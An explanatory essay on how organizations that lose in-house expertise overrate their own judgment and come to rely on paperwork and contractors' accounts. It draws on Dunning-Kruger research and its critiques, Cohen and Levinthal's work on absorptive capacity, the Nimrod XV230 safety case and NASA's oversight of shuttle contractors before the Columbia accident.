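Users quickly expose weak review when they run into the faults right away. Suppose the 40 and 120 escaped faults in the first table had been in payroll software, and staff ran into half of them within a month. Complaints would rise from 20 to 60 while faults found in review fell from 60 to 30. Even a manager who knew nothing about software would see that something was wrong.

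Some faults in a bridge design come to light even if the reviewer misses them. If two drawings disagree about where a beam goes, the builders will find out on site. An agency that records such problems, and asks whether its reviewers should have caught them, gets an early warning if its reviews are getting weaker. The warning is imperfect, because a reviewer who spots clashing drawings may still miss an error in the flood calculations, which construction will not reveal.

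The loss therefore stays hidden mainly where failures are rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to a cause. Delay is especially misleading for an agency that is losing expertise. If a design fault typically takes 15 years to cause visible damage, the condition of the agency's bridges today reflects the work of the reviewers it had 15 years ago. The present staff will get credit for that work, and the results of their own reviews will appear after many of them have left.

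People may dismiss even visible damage if they can think of a harmless explanation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* describes a photograph, taken during a refueling shutdown at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2000, that clearly showed streams of rust running down the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner assumed that water had dripped onto the lid from above, and restarted the reactor. In 2002, workers found that the reactor's own cooling water had leaked out and eaten a football-sized hole in the lid.

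## Why people and organizations overrate the judgment they have left

The bridge agency's managers cannot tell from their records how many faults the reviewers miss, so they might ask the reviewers. An engineer who last designed a bridge ten years ago probably has an opinion about whether she still reviews designs well. Psychologists have studied how far to trust such opinions, mostly by giving people a test and asking how they think they did.

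### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that in many fields people need the same skill to do a task and to judge how well it was done, so people with little skill make more mistakes and are less able to see them. A writer who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and, for the same reason, miss the mistake on rereading.

Kruger and Dunning tested this on Cornell undergraduates. After each test, students estimated their percentile, the percentage of fellow students they had outperformed. In one test, they rated jokes that professional comedians had also rated, then estimated their general ability to recognize what is funny.

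| Test | Students | Actual percentile of the bottom quarter | Their own estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rating jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 62 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 |
| Logic puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 |

The weakest students also overestimated their raw scores. In the logical reasoning test, they got an average of 9.6 out of 20 questions right but thought they had got 14.2 right. The top quarter ranked themselves too low in all four studies.

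A follow-up to the grammar test comes closest to what a design reviewer does. Four to six weeks later, Kruger and Dunning asked the students who had scored in the bottom and top quarters to grade five classmates' tests. The correlation between the grades they gave and the true scores was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their rank. The strong students, having seen how others did, raised their estimates. The weak students did not lower theirs, even though they had just read better work.

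In the logic puzzles, students had to choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if the card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other". The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5. Kruger and Dunning then gave a random half of all the students a short lesson in testing such rules, while the other half did an unrelated task for about ten minutes. All the students then went back over their old answers. In the bottom quarter, those who had taken the lesson lowered their estimate of how many they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who had done the unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

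This is the best evidence for Kruger and Dunning's claim, because they changed the students' skill and the self-assessments changed with it. But the lesson covered the exact method the puzzles required, and nobody in the experiments lost a skill. An engineer whose skill has faded may remember what a thorough review involved and realize she no longer does one, or she may go on rating herself by her past success.

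### The statistical objection

In 2002 the psychologists Joachim Krueger and R. A. Mueller objected that the pattern could arise even if weak and strong students knew equally little about their own performance. Suppose every student guesses the 65th percentile, because most people think they are somewhat better than average and none can tell how the test went. The bottom quarter, which actually averages the 12.5th percentile, will then overrate itself by 52.5 points, while the top quarter, which averages the 87.5th, will underrate itself by 22.5. In the logical reasoning study, the bottom quarter guessed the 62nd percentile and the top quarter the 68th, both close to the 65th.

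Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When guesses follow true scores only loosely, people with extreme scores tend to guess nearer the average. Kruger and Dunning had already objected that regression alone would produce errors of equal size at both ends. The general tendency to feel better than average can explain the unequal errors, because it adds to the overestimate at the bottom and reduces the underestimate at the top. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) fits the data almost perfectly with a model that contains no psychology but accounts for the fact that scores and guesses cannot go beyond the ends of the scale.

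Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, looked for signs of the effect that regression to the mean could not produce. They asked 929 members of the public to rate their own intelligence, then take a standard reasoning test. If low ability damages self-knowledge, low scorers' ratings should scatter more widely, and the line relating ratings to scores should bend. They found no significant difference in scatter and an almost perfectly straight line. They concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect might exist for some skills but could be much smaller than earlier studies reported.

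The philosopher Avram Hiller thinks the way the researchers converted self-ratings into IQ scores may explain this result (*Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, 2023). People rated themselves by marking one of 25 boxes, and the researchers converted a mark in box 20 into an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred reaches. Hiller argues that someone who marks box 20 probably means "better than about 80 percent of people", which is an IQ of about 112. If so, the conversion shrank the errors of low scorers who overrated themselves and enlarged those of high scorers. Hiller acknowledges that he has not proved this.

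Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, repeated the grammar and logical reasoning tests online with about 3,500 people each. They compared two explanations. In the first, everyone is equally good at telling whether an answer is right, and people combine that evidence with what they already believed about their ability. In the second, low scorers are also worse at telling. The second fitted better in both tests. For logical reasoning, the best-fitting version was

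chance of misjudging one's own answer = 0.5 − 0.15 × share of questions answered correctly

A person with no correct answers does no better than chance at judging whether their answers are right, while a person with a perfect score still misjudges 35 percent of their answers. For grammar, the error rate fell only from 45 to 35 percent between the lowest and highest scores. If the model is right, the lack of insight that Kruger and Dunning described is real but modest, and skilled people also lack a good deal of insight.

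Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's regression method to 4,429 people from a survey of Britons born in one week of 1970. They did find that the relationship between measured and self-assessed ability was not a straight line. But their data came from school-age tests and questions such as whether a child was clever, which are very different from an engineer's judgment of her own review.

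### What is left of the effect

Asking people how confident they are in each answer, rather than in their total score, avoids much of the statistical trouble. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* reports that people who did poorly on a knowledge test were not overconfident by this measure. They were fairly unsure of all their answers, including the correct ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to which were wrong. This is consistent with Jansen and colleagues' claim that less skilled people are worse at spotting their own errors, but it contradicts the popular belief that incompetent people are overconfident. A reviewer at the bridge agency who is modest about her ability may still approve a bad foundation design, because she doubts it no more than she doubts the sound ones.

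Even if weak and strong reviewers were equally good at noticing their own mistakes, the weak ones would overrate their work more. The psychology blog Replication Index explains that people who make more mistakes have more to overlook. If two reviewers each notice half of their mistakes, one who makes 4 will overlook 2, and one who makes 20 will overlook 10.

For the agency's managers, the cause matters less than the fact that good and bad performers often rate themselves similarly. *Description of the Dunning-Kruger effect in general surgery residents* found this among trainee surgeons removing gallbladders in São Paulo. The worst and best quarters rated themselves about the same, although their measured performance differed, so a supervisor who relied on the self-ratings could not have told the two groups apart. The study sorted the surgeons into quarters as Kruger and Dunning did, so it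 cannot settle the cause. Confidence is especially likely to drift from performance where independent feedback is weak, according to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on how people assess themselves when they use AI. The agency may wait decades to find out how well a bridge withstands floods.

Kruger and Dunning thought their argument applied only to tasks, such as grammar, where knowing about the task is largely enough to do it. A basketball coach, by contrast, may judge a dunk expertly and know that he cannot perform one. Reviewing a calculation depends on knowledge, so their argument seems to apply to it.

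They also thought that people need some knowledge before they can overrate themselves. Most people, for example, know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. An agency with no engineers might realize that it can't check a foundation calculation. False confidence may be a greater risk while the agency still has engineers who know the vocabulary and can follow the calculation from page to page.

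### Absorptive capacity and lockout

An organization's budget shows how much it thinks it needs to spend on expertise. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) studied how companies make this spending decision. They defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows.

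In research on individual learning, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. A firm needs more than one such well-prepared person, because colleagues must know enough to understand what that person tells them. If one bridge engineer learns of a new kind of cable corrosion, she can do little about it unless the people who write specifications can follow her explanation.

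Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a firm could simply buy this capacity. New specialists need time to learn the firm's own problems and routines, and the firm must already have competent staff to make use of complex knowledge from outside. Kelman's suggestions, recruiting from industry or paying for outside advice, therefore probably work better while the agency still has experienced engineers to work with the recruits or advisers.

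In the extreme case, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again take in new knowledge from it, however valuable. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and give two reasons for it. The firm does not grasp the significance of signals that would change its mind about the field, so it sees no reason to invest. And because new learning builds on old, catching up costs more than keeping up would have.

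The fault counts from the bridge example illustrate both reasons. Suppose the agency could raise its detection rate from 20 back to 60 percent by spending $1 million a year on experienced reviewers. Of the 150 faults in a year's designs, 60 would then escape instead of 120. If each escaped fault costs $25,000 to fix, the reviewers would save $1.5 million. But the agency still assumes its old detection rate, so it believes that only 20 faults escape, at a total cost of $500,000, and it turns the proposal down.

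Some years later the agency learns the true number. By then it has no senior engineers to train recruits, and the same improvement would cost $2 million a year. It rejects the proposal again, and this time the decision is correct if only repair costs are counted.

Cohen and Levinthal describe a similar trap in how firms set their goals. Firms with a lot of expertise see technical opportunities and act on them even when business is good, while firms with little expertise tend to look for something new only after they miss a target such as profit or market share. For years, the bridge agency could meet its targets for budget, staffing and faults found while its reviews got worse. It may not see why it should invest in expertise because, as Cohen and Levinthal write of companies, "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately".

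Cohen and Levinthal's evidence for lockout is thin. They mention that several calculator manufacturers left the industry when electronics replaced electromechanical parts, and that the economist Robert Reich feared Monsanto could never return to a kind of silicon manufacturing it had given up. Both cases fit the theory, but firms also leave a business because they correctly see no profit in it. Cohen and Levinthal also tested statistically whether the conditions for learning in an industry affect how much firms spend on research. The results bear on whether firms value absorptive capacity, but they do not show that firms without it overlook warnings. Bridge design also changes more slowly than electronics, so catching up should be easier.

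Cohen and Levinthal later built a mathematical model of how much a firm invests in absorptive capacity. *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994) assumes that this investment helps a firm exploit outside knowledge and predict where technology is heading. They first analyzed how a monopolist's past investment and uncertainty affect what it does next, then added the threat of a new competitor. Such a model can show that an argument is coherent, but not how often real firms get locked out.

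A published reply, *Comments on “Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm”*, called the work pioneering but questioned whether its findings were valid. It objected that the model ignores a firm's ability to defend itself against a threatening outside technology, and so may explain why firms innovate rather than why they build absorptive capacity. It also found internal inconsistencies, including one between how the model assumes the firm maximizes profit and how sophisticated the firm's probability estimates are. The objection about defense matters more for the bridge agency, which has little to gain commercially from new technology and needs its knowledge mainly to defend itself against bad work.

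### Who is left to object

Cohen and Levinthal's argument is about how much an organization knows, but who leaves also matters. Private firms will often pay the most for the engineers who are best at finding faults. If those engineers leave first, the agency's detection rate falls faster than its headcount, and it loses the people most likely to point out the decline.

Suppose the number of faults that engineers find in review falls steadily from 60 a year to 30 over ten years. An engineer who stayed throughout has seen the number halve and remembers the kinds of fault that used to turn up. A colleague hired in year eight has seen 36, then 33, then 30, and has little reason to think 30 is low. She learned what a thorough review looks like from the people who were there when she arrived.

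An inexperienced engineer might read the old review reports in the archive without lowering her opinion of her own ability. The weak students in Kruger and Dunning's study did not lower theirs after reading better work than their own. The engineer's managers hear fewer complaints about the contractor. As with the fault count, they cannot tell whether there is less to complain about or the people who would have complained have left.

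Departures do not always have this effect. An agency that dismisses its worst reviewers gets better at reviewing, and a recruit from industry may be shocked by what the agency accepts. Long-serving staff do not always have a good standard of comparison either. Cohen and Levinthal cite research by Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen, who found that the longer project groups had been together, the less they communicated with outsiders.

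The argument about who leaves is an inference, since Kruger and Dunning tested individual students and Cohen and Levinthal did not study departures. The closest field evidence is the survey by Liscow and colleagues, in which state highway officials noticed the staff shortage more than its cost. The survey does not show that losing experienced colleagues was the reason.

An organization also isn't necessarily as overconfident as its members. An agency can have a strong engineer check a weak one's work and correct errors the weak engineer would never have found alone. But an agency can also overrate itself even when none of its engineers overrate themselves. Each may know that she is weak on flood calculations and assume that a colleague is checking them.

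## How engineering review turns into checking documents

A bridge agency whose engineers can no longer judge a flood calculation still has to show that someone has judged it. It usually does so with a document, which people can check for completeness without understanding the calculation.

### From a judgment to a file

Suppose a new rule requires the agency to confirm that every new bridge can withstand the worst likely flood, and to keep a flood safety report for each bridge as proof. The contractor knows the design best, so the agency pays the contractor to write the reports. When one arrives, an agency engineer confirms that it has all twelve sections, a signature and the right drawing numbers. This is a *document check*, a review that confirms a required document exists and is complete without judging whether its content is right. At the end of the year, the agency tells its minister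 that every new bridge has a flood safety report, and the minister tells the legislature that the new bridges are safe.

Nobody has lied, and each step has a sensible reason behind it, but the 100 percent figure measures reports, even though the rule was about bridges. While the agency had strong engineers, the figure was a fair guide to the bridges, because an engineer would have sent back a report with a bad calculation. After those engineers leave, the agency still reaches 100 percent, probably sooner than before.

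The British accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar change in *The Audit Society* (1997). Britain had extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power argued that because auditors could rarely judge surgery or teaching directly, they examined each organization's own system for controlling quality. The organization then had to produce procedures, targets and records for them to examine. Power called audits "rituals of verification" because following the accepted procedure can reassure people even when it reveals little about the work. Failures seldom discredit auditing, since people usually blame particular auditors or demand more audits.

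Power was interpreting a trend and did not measure how often audits miss bad work. Some audits do find it, as in the Gujarat experiment once the auditors had better incentives. But those auditors could measure chimney emissions. An audit is more likely to become a ritual when the auditor has only paperwork to examine.

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, by the English judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), quotes Major Holden, a former railway inspector who gave evidence to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash. Holden said that audits of British railway safety cases "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom assessed whether the safety case itself was adequate. He thought the auditors might lack the skill to assess this, or might believe their job was only to check compliance.

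### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, gave the name "probative blindness" to safety work that raises people's confidence more than it adds to their knowledge ("probative" means able to prove something). It has three elements: somebody carries out a specific activity, people intend or believe that it will provide new information about safety, and the organization's beliefs about safety stay the same afterwards.

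One example is the battery of the Boeing 787, which overheated on two aircraft in January 2013. The battery's manufacturer had scanned every unit for defects and rejected fewer than 1 percent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show the defects, so the scans would have looked clean however bad the batteries were. Boeing had estimated in its safety assessment that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000 hours.

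The bridge agency's document check has the same weakness as the scanner. Suppose one design in ten has a serious flood fault, and reviewers never reject a sound design. If they find 60 percent of the faults, about 4 percent of the designs they approve will be faulty. If they find 20 percent, about 8 percent will be. A document check finds none of the faults, so 10 percent of approved designs will be faulty. A minister who thinks the agency still reviews designs as it once did will underestimate the risk by more than half.

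Rae and Alexander's definition could count a test that worked as blind, because a good test of a sound bridge also leaves everybody's beliefs unchanged. They avoided defining blindness by whether beliefs are correct, because people can usually judge that only in hindsight. An agency can instead ask, before it pays for a test or a report, whether the result would differ if the bridge were dangerous. The research covers only four cases, all disasters or serious incidents in which mistaken beliefs about safety played a part, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

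### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. Haddon-Cave (2013) writes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that within 90 seconds of refueling from a tanker aircraft, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke farther back. Six minutes later, the pilot of another aircraft saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

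The defence secretary appointed Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, to find the broader causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and caught fire on a duct that carried air at about 400 degrees through a bay beside a fuel tank.

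Manufacturers had created the danger in three steps. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979 and added permanent in-flight refueling equipment in about 1989. The result was a "zonal hazard", which *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)* (Jones and Wilson, 2016) defines as an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their relative positions. A fuel specialist and an air-conditioning specialist could each check their own system and find nothing wrong.

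Inspecting the aircraft for broken parts might not have helped either. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) set up after the Review, considers it at least as likely as not that nothing on XV230 had failed, according to its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. Somebody had to work out how working parts could together start a fire.

### Three organizations approve a safety case

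The safety case was the ministry's best chance to do this. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required one for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod team carried out the third, with the defense technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Altair, a Polish aviation publication, puts the value of the program at £400,000.

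BAE had to identify the hazards, assess them and show how the aircraft's design or operation dealt with them. According to the Review, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. Haddon-Cave says in his 2017 speech that the customer signed off the supposedly complete safety case during a PowerPoint session.

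The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the project without adequate supervision. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully or otherwise check the work, and it failed to follow its own safety management plan. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the Review called the ministry's monitoring of BAE the "antonym of intelligent". Haddon-Cave concluded that the team had "outsourced its thinking" and had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage.

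An independent adviser should catch this kind of failure, but QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It later signed off BAE's work even though nobody at QinetiQ had read any of the reports. BAE's apparent confidence had given QinetiQ a reason to feel reassured, and QinetiQ's approval then did the same for the ministry. The file recorded that all three organizations agreed, although two of them had not properly read what they were agreeing to.

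The ministry's team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left unresolved, and it classed H73 as "tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review says this should have been a warning.

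### What a competent reader would have asked

The safety case covered the hot duct under hazard H73, but it described the danger incorrectly, in ways that a knowledgeable reader could have discovered. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes the errors, and each suggests a question that such a reader could have asked.

| Claim or omission in the safety case | The actual aircraft | What a reader could have asked |
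|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither | Where is it on the drawings? |
| The duct is in use only when the engines start | The crew routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning | When do crews turn this on? |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Who last looked at it? |
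| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 | How many leaks did mechanics repair last year? |
| No mention of a fuel valve just ahead of the bay | The valve could release fuel during refueling, and the fuel could run back into the bay | Where does overflowing fuel go? |

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the leak estimate was implausibly low. At one leak per million hours, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would require more than 3,400 aircraft flying day and night. If the estimate was for a single coupling rather than a whole aircraft, the discrepancy would be smaller, but comparing the estimate with the repair records would still have raised doubts.

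Answering these questions doesn't require advanced mathematics, but it does require somebody who thinks of the safety case as a description of a real aircraft and knows who can check it. The people who flew and repaired Nimrods at RAF Kinloss could have answered most of them, but they had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The ministry still employed people who knew the aircraft, but the team that approved the safety case did not use their knowledge.

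### Incompetence or carelessness

Haddon-Cave called the making of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". These failings need different remedies. An engineer who could find a fault but doesn't read the report needs more time or closer supervision, while one who reads every page and still misses the fault needs training or a more experienced colleague.

Much of the Nimrod evidence points to carelessness. Counting the hazards marked "open" took no engineering expertise. QinetiQ's staff may have been able to criticize the reports, but they didn't read them. BAE's concealment was dishonest, and it also falls outside Rae and Alexander's method, which assumes that people acted reasonably on what they believed.

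The third phase is better evidence of weak judgment, because the ministry's team had to decide how dangerous H73 was and got it wrong. But the team might have reached a better answer if it had asked mechanics about leaks. Nobody tested whether the same people could have spotted the danger with the full reports and enough time. The episode shows that a detailed safety case can win approval without being read properly, but it is weaker evidence that the ministry had lost the ability to read one properly.

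The need for knowledge is clearer in a food-safety case that *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares with Nimrod. A butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of disease had a written hazard analysis claiming that his meat cooled faster than was physically possible, and inspectors failed to notice. An inspector who did not know how fast meat cools could have read every line and had no reason to object.

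Carelessness and incompetence can be hard to separate. Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. People may accept a safety document without studying it because it seems to confirm what they already believe, or because they know too little about fuel systems to doubt it. The ministry was also trying to cut its logistics organization's output costs by 20 percent in five years, despite a 1998 warning about the strain on Nimrod safety. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that officers who wanted to get ahead once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of the budget. Haddon-Cave criticized named individuals severely, but he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety". He thought the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

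### What documents are good for

Still, an agency would not be safer without documents. According to MOD guidance, written records of safety decisions help compensate for high staff turnover and weak corporate memory. At the bridge agency, an engineer hired next year could open an old flood report, see what river level the designer assumed and compare it with recent floods. Without the report, she would have to work out the assumption from the finished bridge or ask a designer who may have retired.

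A written claim is also easier to challenge than a general assurance. A customer has little to check if a contractor merely says that an aircraft is safe, but if the contractor writes that a particular bay has a fire suppression system, anybody can look in the bay and see whether it does. The Review could identify so many errors in the Nimrod safety case because its makers had put their claims in writing.

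Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the military to write its own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose work the authority's manual summarizes, adds that safety cases require one skill to build the argument and another to criticize it, and that organizations often overlook the second.

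Staff also need access to the document. The Nimrod safety case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

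## How overseers come to rely on the overseen for information

The Nimrod team at least had BAE's reports, even if it did not read them carefully. A buyer that has lost more of its experts may also need the contractor to explain such reports. Most of what the buyer knows about the work then comes from the contractor doing it.

### From checking the work to reading about it

When the bridge agency had 40 engineers, they reworked the most important calculations for every new bridge. Ten years later, the 17 who remain have time to do this for only one design in five, and they read the contractor's summaries of the others. If a figure in a summary looks odd, an agency engineer phones the contractor's designer, who knows the calculation best, and usually accepts the explanation. When the contract is up for renewal, the agency's best evidence about the contractor's performance is the contractor's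 own list of the faults it found and fixed.

Phoning the designer is sensible and often clears up a misunderstanding in minutes, but an agency that relies on these calls gradually loses the benefit of a separate check. Suppose a year's designs contain 100 faults and the contractor's own checkers find 60. If the agency's engineers then find half of the other 40, 20 go undetected. If the agency only reads the contractor's account, all 40 go undetected, because even an honest contractor cannot report faults it doesn't know about.

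A second check by the agency's engineers is less useful if they tend to miss the same faults as the contractor's engineers. This may well happen when the agency's engineers learned their methods from the contractor.

### NASA hands over the shuttle

In the Apollo years, NASA prided itself on having enough in-house technical skill to oversee its contractors. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) describes how this changed in the 1990s, when the space shuttle's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power. By 1994, the shuttle program managed 86 contracts with 56 companies. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space program, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to have a single business operate it with much less government oversight.

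NASA gave the work, without competition, to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing bought Rockwell's half soon after NASA signed the contract in October 1996. United Space Alliance had to meet a series of safety conditions before it could earn performance fees, and it kept 35 percent of any savings. By one estimate, the contract saved NASA more than $1 billion in its first six years. NASA had once expected it to save at least half that much every year by the early 2000s.

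The contract also changed what NASA's staff did. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the contractor would in principle provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept "insight" through reviews and metrics. An engineer doing oversight might look at a repaired heat tile, for example, while one with insight would look at the contractor's count of repairs that had passed inspection. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. At the Kennedy Space Center, a government team and a contractor team had traditionally checked each other's engineering. In 1995, a senior engineer wrote to President Clinton to defend this practice.

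NASA's shuttle staff shrank faster than the contractors' staff did.

| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractor employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| Contractor employees for each NASA employee | 7.0 | 9.2 | +32% |

The number of NASA headquarters staff working on the shuttle fell from 120 to 12. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over the growing work of monitoring contracts. The Board concluded that NASA had come to rely more on United Space Alliance and its subcontractors to identify, track and resolve problems. If the contractor missed a problem, NASA had fewer ways to find out.

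In November 1996, a panel that advised NASA on safety reviewed the new contract and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. NASA had signed it only a month earlier, so the panel could judge the plan but had seen little of how it worked in practice.

Even after the accident, the Board found no evidence that moving many of the contracts to one company had by itself added technical risk, but it concluded that the accompanying transfer of responsibilities had complicated the program and created barriers to communication. According to a statement by IFPTE, a union that represents NASA engineers and has an interest in opposing outsourcing, Board member and space historian John Logsdon called it a mistake for NASA to hand over safety responsibilities and do "insight instead of oversight".

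### A tool built for small debris

About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA's photo analysts noticed the strike the next day but could not see whether it had done any damage. Of the three camera sites best placed to film it, one lost track of the shuttle, one had an out-of-focus lens, and the third showed only the upper side of the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought cuts to the budget and camera crews had weakened NASA's ability to film launches. NASA therefore had little evidence of its own to check its contractors' conclusions against.

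Boeing engineers worked through the holiday weekend on the problem. They estimated that the foam was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at some 750 feet per second, which later proved remarkably accurate. To work out the damage, they turned to Crater, a Boeing model that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from the heat of re-entry:

*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)<sup>0.45</sup> × *d* × *ρ*<sub>P</sub><sup>0.27</sup> × (*V* − *V*\*)<sup>2/3</sup> ÷ (*S*<sub>T</sub><sup>1/4</sup> × *ρ*<sub>T</sub><sup>1/6</sup>)

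Here *p* is the depth of the damage, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*<sub>P</sub> are the length, diameter and density of the foam. *V* is the speed at which the foam drives into the tile, *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S*<sub>T</sub> and *ρ*<sub>T</sub> are the tile's strength and density. Engineers chose the number 0.0195 to fit experiments rather than deriving it from theory.

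For debris of a given shape, density and speed, doubling the diameter doubles the depth Crater predicts. An analyst can therefore enter any diameter and get an answer, but only tests can show whether the answer is right. Engineers had tested Crater on small pieces because nobody believed larger ones could hit the shuttle.

| | Range covered by tests | Columbia analysis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
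| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam was three times as wide as the model's upper limit and had 400 times the volume of the largest test piece. At the time, the engineers thought the volume ratio was about 640. But the foam's shape, density and speed were all within the tested range, so much of the analysis would have looked sound to a reviewer who was checking inputs one by one.

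The Boeing engineer in Houston who ran Crater had formal training in it but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. He did not consult the more experienced analysts at Boeing's site in Huntington Beach, California, who had performed or supervised such work on every earlier mission.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which suggested that hot gas might burn through the aluminum beneath. The engineers discounted this result on the grounds that Crater had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred in tests with small debris, and that its equation did not account for a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. However, no test or theory showed that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger.

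They reasoned similarly about the front edge of the wing, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon. They used a related equation, based on 1984 tests with ice, which predicted that debris would penetrate at angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios the foam struck the edge at 21 degrees, but they judged that it would not break through because foam is less dense than ice.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Brain Drain Linked to Shuttle Disaster* reports that after the accident, investigators fired a block of foam of roughly the right size at a replica of the wing's edge at 777 feet per second, and it blew a gaping hole. The engineers had been thinking about how deeply ice might gouge the surface, but the foam broke through by blunt force.

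### How the doubts dropped out

NASA and contractor engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team, led jointly by Pam Madera of United Space Alliance and Rodney Rocha of NASA. On January 24, Boeing and United Space Alliance staff presented its findings to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support for the mission. The presenters stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that they had used Crater on debris far larger than anything in its database. They concluded that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight.

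An hour later, McCormack summarized this for the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, without showing them the presentation's charts. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and said there was a lot of uncertainty about the foam's size, angle and point of impact. He did not mention that Crater was being used outside its tested range. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, confirmed with him that the worst result would be some tile repairs after landing.

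According to the Board, nobody at the meeting asked a technical question or requested a written account of the analysis. The official minutes left out the foam. A manager who didn't understand the equation could still have asked whether anyone had tested it on a piece this big, or how often the analyst had used it.

NASA's safety staff did not provide a separate check either. Another contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, supplied safety representatives to both the Debris Assessment Team and the room that supported mission control. On January 28, a representative asked whether safety staff had taken part in the decision that the strike was harmless, and was told that the company's engineer on the team had been involved and agreed with the analysis.

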